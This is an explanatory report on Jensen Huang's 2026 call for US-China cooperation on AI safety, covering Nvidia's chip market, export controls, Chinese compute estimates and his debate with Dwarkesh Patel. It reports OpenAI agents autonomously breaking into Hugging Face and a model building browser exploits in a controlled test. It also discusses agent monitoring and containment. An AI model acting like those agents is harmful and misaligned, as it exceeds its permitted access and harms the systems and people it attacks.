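# Jensen Huang's call for US-China cooperation on AI safety

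## Jensen Huang, Nvidia and the AI rivalry between the United States and China

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said in London on 14 October 2026 that American and Chinese developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should work together so that the technology advances safely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *黄仁勋：英伟达在AI安全上“绝对必须”与中国公司合作* (2026) that he told the broadcaster CNBC the way to do this was to talk.

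Huang co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years. He resigned on 12 November 2026, four weeks after the London remarks, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, Nvidia announced that day. His remarks in October received much of their attention because he still headed the company that supplies most of the world's AI computing power.

### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the output improves, and running it means passing each user's request through them. Both consist of multiplications and additions, far more than an ordinary processor could do in a reasonable time, but most of these calculations can be done at the same time. AI chips specialise in this kind of parallel arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on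 the industry, names Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell lines among the leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*.

*Compute* is the usual word for the computing power that such chips provide. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, cost $34,000 at release, and building a leading model takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. A hundred thousand H100s at that price would cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown.

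By the end of 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI. Google came second by volume, mainly with chips for its own data centres, and China's Huawei accounted for about 6% of the chips of 2025. These shares are nearly a year old, and Nvidia's may have slipped since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between two consecutive quarters of 2026. Still, Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres.

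Most of this money comes from a few very large buyers. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing with the US securities regulator, lists $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue under "hyperscale", the companies that run the biggest data centres. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. By Epoch AI's count, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google holds about a quarter of the world total, and Epoch AI estimates that most of this runs on chips Google designed, whereas the other four got most of their compute from Nvidia.

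The developers of the best-known models often rent computing power from these buyers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mainly uses Nvidia chips but reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Axios, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), counts OpenAI and its rival Anthropic among Nvidia's customers.

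All this gave Huang leverage that few other people in the debate had. In London he also said that he would stop supplying chips to a customer who was developing unsafe AI, though he would talk to the customer first, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). It is less clear how much effect this would have. Chips already in a data centre would keep working, and a developer that rents its compute would lose it only if the cloud company cooperated. Huang had even less leverage in China. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter after October assumes no revenue from data-centre compute there, and the company cannot threaten to withhold chips it is not selling. With Chinese developers, Huang had to rely on his standing in the industry and on the people he knew.

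### What AI safety means, and which models it concerns

*AI safety* is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that incidents like this have made calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards more urgent. Nvidia has since announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face.

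Much of the worry concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This group changes every few months. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index combines the results of many tests into one number.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep control of these models, and customers use them on the developer's terms. By contrast, anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, run them on their own machines and alter them. Press reports often call such models "open-source". According to Fortune (2026), a closed model is easier for customers to deploy because the developer operates and maintains it, but an open one leaves them freer to inspect and adapt it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM 5.3, from the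 Chinese company Z.ai, are open-weight models.

The difference matters for safety because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Epoch AI tested whether one such model, GLM 5.3, could exploit published security fixes, which reveal where a flaw was before every user has installed the fix. Working in an offline test environment, the model used the fixes to develop attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each and without human input. Opening one of the resulting web pages in Firefox would have let an attacker read files from the user's computer. Epoch AI could not reproduce the result with Google's Chrome, and a controlled test is not evidence of widespread attacks. But the model is available to anyone, in any country, so a Chinese company's release decisions affect the safety of Americans. Mistakes by American companies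 can also affect others, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How far apart the two countries are

The United States leads, and how large the lead looks depends on whether one counts chips or compares models.

The gap between the United States and China in AI chips is very large. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI compute shipped worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. This is partly because of American *export controls*, which ban the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries or require a license for it. In April 2025, Washington extended the controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and later that year it partly loosened them. Smugglers also evade the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of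 the country's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The gap in models is much narrower. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the main Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Tom's Hardware, in *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*, judged it weaker than Anthropic's Fable 5, then at the frontier, but comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at a third of the cost. OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-5.6 Sol. The best Chinese model of the summer was therefore about one release behind, which fits Lim and Kok's September description, "slightly behind".

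That comparison probably overstates China's position now, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after it. It also covers only released models. Even so, China has stayed fairly close to the frontier with about a seventh of the American compute, and people disagree sharply about how. One American explanation is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

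The involvement of an intelligence agency in that dispute is a sign that both governments see AI as a matter of national security. A model that can break into a browser is useful to spy services as well as criminals, and the same general-purpose systems can serve weapons programmes. Washington fears losing its lead. In a September essay that called for a slowdown on safety grounds, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". Beijing fears that the United States will use its control over the supply of chips to keep China second. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China regards the "zero sum" mindset of the United States as the main problem.

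This makes safety proposals hard to trust. Beijing has said that it takes AI safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, and a joint limit on new models could easily do that. American officials also have reason for suspicion, since whatever Chinese developers learn from an exchange about safety might help them build stronger models. Both suspicions are understandable, and any plan for cooperation has to overcome them. How difficult that is depends a good deal on who is supposed to cooperate.

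### Companies, researchers and governments

Cooperation on AI safety can happen between companies, between researchers or between governments, and Huang's remarks in London moved quickly from one to another. 新浪财经 reported in *黄仁勋称绝对必须与中国AI合作* (2026) that when a journalist asked how Nvidia meant to work with Chinese AI companies, Huang answered that it would be through dialogue. He then said he was in touch with a number of Chinese AI researchers and wanted the United States to do more of the same.

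Cooperation between companies could mean that Anthropic and Moonshot warn each other about a dangerous flaw, or agree on tests a model must pass before release. Companies can change their models without waiting for a law, but they are also direct competitors. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American developers lobbying Washington in July to shut Chinese models out of the market. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments agree. Nvidia sells chips to the developers and can talk to all of them, but it cannot make safety promises on behalf of a model that somebody else trains.

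Scientists can cooperate more informally, without a treaty. They can compare methods for testing models or publish results that the other side can check. This report calls such regular exchange between scientists of the two countries *research dialogue*, and it is the form of cooperation that Huang asked for. In a related form, *track-two dialogue*, experts who do not officially represent their governments discuss policy, often intending their ideas to reach officials. Both forms are limited because a researcher who becomes convinced of a danger cannot order anyone to act on it. Some researchers also work for the competing companies, which decide what they may share.

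Governments can give such orders, change the export controls, and officially warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States proposed a system for such warnings in September 2026, and the two sides agreed that month on an *incident channel*, a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. However, official talks bring in the whole rivalry, from chips to distillation, and officials depend on others for much of what they know. Lim and Kok noted that the American proposal did not involve the private sector, although private companies build and run most of the systems that the warnings would cover.

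## What Huang said in October 2026

Huang made the call at a press briefing in London on the evening of Wednesday 14 October, and CNBC reported it the next day. He was touring Europe ahead of an Nvidia event in Berlin. He had already argued in April that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, made a dialogue with China necessary, according to The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026). In London he said only a few sentences about China, some of them ambiguous.

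### The London briefing

Huang started from the premise that AI is a powerful and potentially dangerous technology. In September he had called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, and on the day of the briefing he told Bloomberg that people were more worried than they should be. These views are broadly compatible, since someone can think a technology is dangerous and also that engineers know how to make it safe. Huang compared AI to cars. He opposed slamming on the brakes and wanted seat belts, by which he meant smarter safety standards, monitoring and accident prevention, as IT Home (2026) reported in *英伟达黄仁勋：AI发展不能急刹车，但必须装“安全带”*.

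This modest view of the danger makes cooperation easier in one respect, because American and Chinese developers can share ways to stop an agent from breaking into someone else's servers without agreeing on whether AI could wipe out humanity. It also limits what the cooperation would achieve. The researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who want to slow development down are worried about AI that nobody can control, and safeguards against ordinary accidents would not address that.

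Huang then said that Nvidia "absolutely must" work with Chinese AI companies to monitor the risks. 凤凰网, carrying a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha, gives those two words in English. The fuller remark that the Chinese reports attribute to him uses a milder verb, meaning "ought to", and a broader subject, an unspecified "we" that could mean Nvidia and the Chinese companies or the AI industries of both countries. The strongest wording therefore applies to Nvidia, the only party in the story that does not build the most capable models itself.

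He did not explain what the companies would monitor. He may have meant monitoring AI agents as they work, with a second model that reads what an agent is doing and raises an alarm or stops it when it tries something it should not. He used the word that way with Bloomberg, when he called for faster development of monitoring technologies and said "AI is that monitor". But monitoring can also mean tracking the industry, for example which models can break into a browser and what has already gone wrong with them.

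Which of these he meant matters because they would require different amounts of disclosure. Nvidia could develop software that monitors agents and offer it to Chinese companies much as it offers its other software, if export rules allow, and nobody would have to reveal much. Tracking dangerous abilities and accidents across the industry is harder. Companies such as Moonshot and Anthropic would have to disclose embarrassing or commercially valuable facts about their own models to a foreign competitor or a third party they both trust, and Nvidia cannot force them to.

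Huang cited his own contacts with Chinese AI researchers as an example of the dialogue he wanted. 凤凰网 gives no names, institutions or subjects for these conversations. They are plausible, since Chinese developers have worked with Nvidia's chips and software for years, but that also makes it hard to tell how much they had to do with safety. They could have been about testing a model for dangerous abilities, or about getting it to run faster on Nvidia's H20 chip.

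He did not say who in the United States should do more of this. If he meant officials, they had already started when the two governments agreed on the incident channel the month before. If he meant scientists and companies, the government would have a smaller but still useful role in clarifying what Americans may legally discuss with Chinese colleagues.

### A rival, not an enemy

Huang made a second set of remarks in October that was published only after he had resigned. EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* (2026), published on 15 November, summarises an interview recorded in October. It does not name the interviewer or the outlet, or give an exact date, so it is unclear whether Huang gave the interview before or after he made similar remarks in London.

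He called China a rival rather than an enemy in this interview, and argued that Washington and Beijing need to keep talking about AI safety. The London briefing had been mostly about companies and researchers, so this may put more emphasis on governments, though journalists often write "Washington and Beijing" when they mean the two countries. He also said that China's AI research workforce was unmatched, which is a reason for dialogue that the reports of the briefing don't include. If a large share of the people who understand these systems work in China, American safety researchers who never speak to them will miss much of what there is to know.

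Huang's distinction between a rival and an enemy only weakly supports his case for cooperation on safety, because enemies cooperate on safety too. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because each thought the other might destroy it. The distinction matters far more for trade. Many people would sell advanced chips to a rival but hardly anyone would sell them to an enemy, and Huang wanted to sell them. According to EconoTimes, he did not specify what might change his position on chip sales to China. A sceptic can therefore read "rival, not enemy" as an argument about Nvidia's market that also supports talking about safety. But the argument for talking is no weaker because Huang stands to gain.

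### The threat to cut off a customer

When Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang in an interview on 14 October whether Nvidia would stop supplying developers of unsafe AI, he replied, "It's a hypothetical, but yes," according to The Straits Times. He said he would want to talk to the customer first. He also saw a limit to how far Nvidia would judge what other companies did with its technology, because the technology is general-purpose and "we don't run other people's companies".

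Huang gave no test for what counts as unsafe, which makes the threat difficult to use because developers can't tell what behaviour to avoid. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been enough to stop deliveries, or whether it would have been enough if a smaller customer had been responsible. According to EconoTimes, Huang also stressed in the interview recorded in October that leading AI firms can choose whether to use Nvidia's hardware and software. He was rebutting the idea that Nvidia's customers are locked in, but this choice also means that a customer he cut off could at least partly switch to other suppliers.

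Still, Nvidia has refused buyers before. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers who build unsafe AI* that the company drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and that the stricter vetting left more than half of its previous customers in the region without clearance. The purpose was presumably to keep chips from reaching China through middlemen, which required Nvidia to check who its buyers were. Judging whether a buyer's model is safe requires access to the model and people who know how to test it. Nvidia can turn away many paying customers when it has a clear rule and a strong reason, but Huang gave no rule for carrying out his threat.

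Most of what he told Bloomberg, though, favoured building more. He described safety fears as growing pains in an industry full of young companies, called some of the concern "self-imposed", and said the industry was doing a "horrible job" of explaining the benefits of AI. He wanted to speed up monitoring and containment (restricting the files, networks and accounts that an agent can reach). Dina notes that Nvidia is building a team to vet agents before customers deploy them, on the reasoning that lack of trust now holds agents back more than lack of ability. If the vetting works, customers will use more agents, which will require more chips.

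That commercial interest means Huang's list of remedies was selective. He recommended the safety measures that go together with selling more computing power, and he opposed the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed in September. Containment is still a reasonable idea. OpenAI's agents could not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had isolated them properly, and a Chinese developer could make the same mistake.

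### Britain as host, and $250 million of computing time

Huang said he had also urged Britain to talk more with China, and that Britain's intellectual capital (its scientists and universities) put it in a position to bring others together. Chinese reports differ slightly on what Britain would host. 凤凰网 reported that it could convene many conversations around the world about AI in general, while Guancha reported that it could convene a global dialogue on AI safety. A dialogue on safety would be more useful, since participants in a meeting about AI in general can easily spend their time on investment.

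The suggestion has a precedent in the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both the United States and China signed the summit's declaration. With a third country as host, American and Chinese scientists would not have to ask each other for an invitation, and neither government would appear to have requested the meeting. But Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, and Beijing may not regard it as neutral. Britain would also have to persuade companies based elsewhere to send knowledgeable people who are allowed to discuss what they know.

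Nvidia also promised $250 million worth of time on advanced computers over five years for British research on AI safety. The University of Oxford, University College London and other institutions will use it to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents, according to The Straits Times. Dina stresses that the gift is "compute, not cash". Universities can use it to run large experiments but not to pay the researchers who design them. The gift probably costs Nvidia less than $250 million, because the company makes the chips.

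In the interview recorded in October, Huang put Nvidia's investments in the wider AI industry over the previous five years at nearly $100 billion, about 400 times this sum. The comparison is not quite fair, since an investor hopes to get the money back. An average of $50 million of computing a year could still change what academic safety researchers can test, because they rarely have the machines to study large models at realistic scale.

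The gift's announced purpose does not concern China, and its connection with Huang's call is indirect. If British groups publish better ways to contain agents, Chinese developers can benefit from using those methods without any dialogue.

Ingham (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* that Huang warned Britain it could not rely on proprietary systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for critical work and should adopt open models instead. A British hospital or bank that followed his advice might well run a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, and would then want to know how its developer had tested it. Britain may therefore have its own reason to care about what Chinese developers do. Huang could have used this to argue for the dialogue, and it is a better argument than the general appeal to work together.

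### What he left open

Huang did not name an organisation to run the dialogue or set an agenda or date. He did not propose tests that American and Chinese models should both pass, limits that neither side should cross, or any way for one side to verify that the other keeps an agreement.

Suppose a Chinese company is about to release an open-weight model that can turn published security fixes into working attacks, as GLM 5.3 did in Epoch AI's test. Suppose also that an American researcher has found a good way to measure this ability and explains it to a colleague at the company. The conversation helps because the company can now run the test, but it may still decide that the result is acceptable, or that a competitor will release a similar model next month anyway. For the test to change the outcome, the companies would need to have agreed beforehand what result is bad enough to delay a release.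 They would also need some assurance that the others ran the test honestly, because otherwise a company that waits would lose customers.

Huang's proposal is enough for the company to learn how to run the test. Scientists can exchange methods without a treaty, and they can check a method by trying it. Verification becomes necessary when someone makes a promise that requires some sacrifice, and Huang asked nobody to make one. That made his call easy to agree with, but it also meant the call could not by itself settle any of the disputes between the two countries.

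Huang had cited Mythos as a reason for dialogue six months earlier, and by October he could have named one concrete thing for the researchers to work on, such as a shared test for dangerous hacking skills. It would be unfair to expect a full plan from a press briefing. People often start talking before they know what they will agree on, and officials in Washington and Beijing might have disliked a detailed proposal from the head of an American chip company.

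### How others took the call

Chinese-language media picked up the CNBC story fastest. On the evening of 15 October, Beijing time, Guancha, 凤凰网 and the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (*黄仁勋：英伟达必须与中国AI公司合作*, 2026) published reports within an hour of each other. By the next morning, 新浪财经 was carrying a China News Service item that opened with a hashtag, in the style of the social network Weibo, about Huang saying that cooperation with Chinese AI was an absolute must. The hashtag shows that editors expected interest, but not how many people were interested.

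Only the headline on 凤凰网's own report, out of these four, mentions safety. The other three say that Nvidia or Huang must work with Chinese AI or Chinese AI companies, which someone who reads only the headline could mistake for business news. The articles do explain that he was talking about risks. 凤凰网 also reported that Huang had become a leading opponent of the tighter regulation sought by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, so it did not present him as speaking for the whole American industry. His remarks to Bloomberg were reported separately. Zhitong Finance (2026), in *黄仁勋欧洲行谈AI安全*, led with the threat to cut off chips and his description of safety fears as growing pains.

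English-language coverage focused more on other things Huang said that week than on his China remarks. Bloomberg and Dina concentrated on the unsafe customer, and Ingham, writing for a British business magazine, on the warning about closed models. A week later, Basu's *"I am giving you money!" Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI* (2026), published by Axios, described the European tour as a multibillion-dollar push to get countries to build their own AI. That description was fair, since Huang had come to Europe mainly to do business and cooperation with China was one topic among many.

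The American, Chinese and British governments do not seem to have responded publicly to Huang's call, and the four Chinese-language reports quote no officials. Officials had little to respond to, since Huang had asked for more conversation and not for a particular decision. The US and Chinese governments were also already preparing talks of their own.

The day after Huang resigned, MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, wrote that he expected the dialogue to go ahead the following week as planned, before a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He also predicted that American politicians would tighten chip controls and might reopen the debate about banning Chinese models. Later interest in Huang has centred on chips. In the British magazine Prospect, Hilton, in *Jensen Huang*, looked ahead to Huang's testimony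 in Congress, where she thought lawmakers might seek clarity on American chip policy while Beijing listened.

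## The case Huang made for talking to China in April and July 2026

Huang had explained his reasoning at greater length in two interviews earlier in the year. On 15 April, days after Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, he argued about China for more than half an hour with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On 21 July, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he told Axios why he thought Americans should be free to use Chinese models. He made most of his argument for dialogue on the podcast. In the July interview he added a claim about openness that supports the argument in some ways and weakens it in others.

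### The argument on the podcast

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system designed mainly for security. The company gave the model only to selected companies and officials, so they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar tool. Patel asked Huang whether the United States would be in danger if Chinese companies had enough chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

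In the transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Huang's answer comes in pieces, between remarks about Nvidia's market. Put in order, the part about safety has four premises:

1. China has the chips, energy and researchers to build models like Mythos anyway.
2. Withholding American chips therefore does not remove the danger.
3. Both countries gain from agreeing on what people must not use AI for.
4. Researchers can reach that agreement by talking to each other.

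Huang concluded that a research dialogue with China was "probably the safest thing to do". He said such contact was "glaringly missing" and blamed the American habit of treating China as an adversary, though he had called it one himself a moment earlier.

Huang's claims about chips and his claims about agreement are more independent than he made them sound. Someone who thinks China is desperately short of chips, and should stay that way, can still want the two countries' scientists to talk. The chip claims make talking more urgent, because if the United States cannot keep China from building a model like Mythos, it needs some other way to avoid being attacked with one.

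Huang wanted AI agents to monitor other agents, a view he repeated in October. He said the startups building these monitoring agents need open models, many of which come from China.

### Patel's objections and Huang's replies

Patel said he had not made up his mind about selling chips to China and would play devil's advocate. He first cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, because export controls keep its manufacturers from buying the machines that print the finest circuits. A Chinese company might eventually train a model like Mythos, he said, but American companies would do so first and could patch their software in the meantime. He added that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, and that Chinese developers say compute is their bottleneck.

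Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have more. But he thought Patel's scenario worked only if China had no compute at all. He said China was the world's second-largest computing market, with cheap energy and empty data centres that were fully powered. It could "gang up" four or ten times as many older chips to make up for their weakness, he said, and it already had enough compute for a dangerous model.

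Patel doubted that China could make enough chips, or enough of the fast memory that supplies them with data. Huang replied that Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips. He said Huawei was also a networking company, so it knew how to connect them into one large machine. He added that most progress in AI had come from better algorithms, and that Chinese researchers were very good at these, partly because they had had to make do with limited computing power.

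They then argued about whether the United States benefits when Chinese models run on American chips. Patel asked Huang to consider a Chinese company that gets the next Mythos first and uses it, on Nvidia hardware, to find holes in American software. Huang said this would not be good and should not be allowed to happen. Patel asked how building on American technology would prevent the attack. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said. When Patel answered that an early lead would at least give Americans time to prepare, Huang asked why the chip industry should lose an entire market for the sake of one model company. His complaint about who pays for export controls is fair, but it does not address Patel's point about preparation.

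Patel next compared compute to enriched uranium, which has good uses but which countries still don't ship to their rivals. Huang called this a lousy analogy, since the same logic would cover memory chips and electricity, and China can make AI chips itself. Patel asked how compute was not a weapon if it could run a model that breaks into American software. Huang returned to dialogue, saying the way to solve that problem was to talk with researchers, China and all other countries so that people don't use the technology that way. His case depends on dialogue more here than anywhere else, but he gave it only two sentences before returning to chips.

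Patel's best objection, which came late, was that his argument did not need a threshold, because any additional compute helps to train a better model. Huang answered that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements are true, and they don't conflict. Patel also asked how Huang could say both that China would do the same thing without Nvidia and that it wants Nvidia's chips because they are better. Huang said that buyers take the only choice they have, and that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program. But a chip that is easier to program also lets the same engineers get more done, so Huang's answer concedes part of Patel's point. When Patel finally asked him to acknowledge that selling compute to China has a potential downside, Huang instead named the downside of giving up the market and letting Chinese technology become the world's standard.

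In Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economist Noah Smith judged Patel's case coherent, though dependent on many assumptions, and Huang's reply less coherent. That seems right on chips. Withholding them can delay a danger without removing it, and Anthropic was using a delay to get software repaired.

### How much computing power China has

Huang said that the compute behind Mythos was "fairly mundane" and "abundantly available in China". He didn't say how much compute Mythos used, but several figures exist for China's compute.

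In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counted China's chips by how Chinese companies got them. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak calculating speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's.

| How China gets the compute | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
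| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented or used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's compute. A colleague independently estimated how much compute China's AI services must be using and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though he allowed that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The share is lower under other definitions. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and rented capacity.

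By ChinaTalk's figures, China has a great deal of compute, but over a third of it is outside China and only about a third comes from Chinese designers. China has most of the rest because somebody sold, smuggled or rented out foreign chips, which counts against the claim that withholding them makes little difference. Huang also told Patel that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else, which, if true, would make his claim that China has plenty harder to defend. By Epoch AI's count of chips shipped since 2022, the US lead over China is about sevenfold.

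His figures for Chinese production were also too high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025, not millions, and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 have that of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put the share at about 4%. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data. Huawei has relied partly on a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

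Huang also said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. Most of those go into cars, washing machines and industrial motors. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* calculates that matching the arithmetic of one Nvidia B200 would take about 20,000 typical car microcontrollers, so the 60% figure has hardly any bearing on AI.

The idea of combining many weaker AI chips deserves to be taken more seriously. ChinaTalk objects that chips in a large cluster must constantly exchange results, which is slow. In a group of eight B200s, the memory can deliver 64 terabytes per second to the chips, but the links between chips carry only 14.4. The more chips a job needs, the more time they spend waiting for each other's results. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* replies that Huawei should be judged by its whole systems, including optical networking and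 software, rather than chip by chip. Epoch AI partly agrees. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips into one fast group, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72, and Epoch AI says linking chips this way is arguably where Huawei competes best.

There is also a practical demonstration. The Chinese delivery company Meituan said that it had trained a model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations in a training run at six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and trained on some 35 trillion tokens, so

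6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ calculations.

Cunningham estimates that the chips could do this in about 33 days and found Meituan's account feasible. LongCat is far behind the frontier, though. For a run the size of Kimi K3's, he estimates 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, with a range of 33 to 146 days, against about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make around 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026, so one such run would occupy about a sixth of the year's supply for seven weeks. The run might also use only a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop the model, because the developer has to try many designs first. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

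Huang was right that China can train strong models on its own hardware, but it does so slowly and expensively, and it has much less capacity left over for experiments or for running millions of copies of a model. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* points out that more compute remains useful past any threshold, because finding better algorithms also takes compute.

The United States does get the interval Patel describes, but it is short. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The leading open-weight models in its tests were Chinese. A few months is enough time to patch a browser but probably not enough for a hospital with old machines. Huang could have made a better case by saying that the United States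 should use the interval to talk to China.

### Whether researchers can bind a state

In April Huang asked for more than he did in October. He wanted researchers from both countries to agree on what not to use AI for, which would mean promising what other people will do. A DeepSeek researcher can influence what the company's model refuses to do but has no say over what China's Ministry of State Security does with a copy, just as nobody at OpenAI chooses the National Security Agency's targets.

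The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called Huang's answer on Mythos "especially poor" because it relies on getting China to agree not to use AI for bad purposes. The criticism is hard to answer on espionage. Governments value hacking because they can do it secretly, and even treaties have failed to stop comparable programmes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, staffed by its own scientists. Some Chinese developers may also be closer to the state's hackers than a conversation between colleagues would suggest. A report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with another House committee on 20 November includes an annex on Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

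Neither government has much reason to cheat on precautions against criminals and accidents, though, because neither wants a ransomware gang to have a model like Mythos or an agent to escape a laboratory's test environment. Scientists have led governments to rules of this kind before. In 1975 molecular biologists from several countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The following year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

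Researchers can work out the terms of an agreement by talking, but they cannot make a state keep it. Huang may have seen this, since he told Patel that the dialogue should include China and "all the countries" as well as the researchers. But he never said how talks between scientists would bind their governments. That is the whole difficulty in preventing a deliberate attack by a state, the danger Patel kept raising.

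### Kimi K3 and the Axios interview

Three months later, Huang was defending Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion per token, which makes it cheaper to run. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell. The White House reportedly considered requiring American companies that use Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach.

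Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use these models. He called it a misconception that they contain a backdoor to Beijing. A company can download a model, retrain it, add its own safeguards and run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. He also argued that openness makes AI more secure because outside researchers can examine a model, expose its weaknesses and build defences. Relying on a single model worldwide, he said, would create a single point of failure. Cheap models also suited Nvidia, since wider use of AI increases demand for chips.

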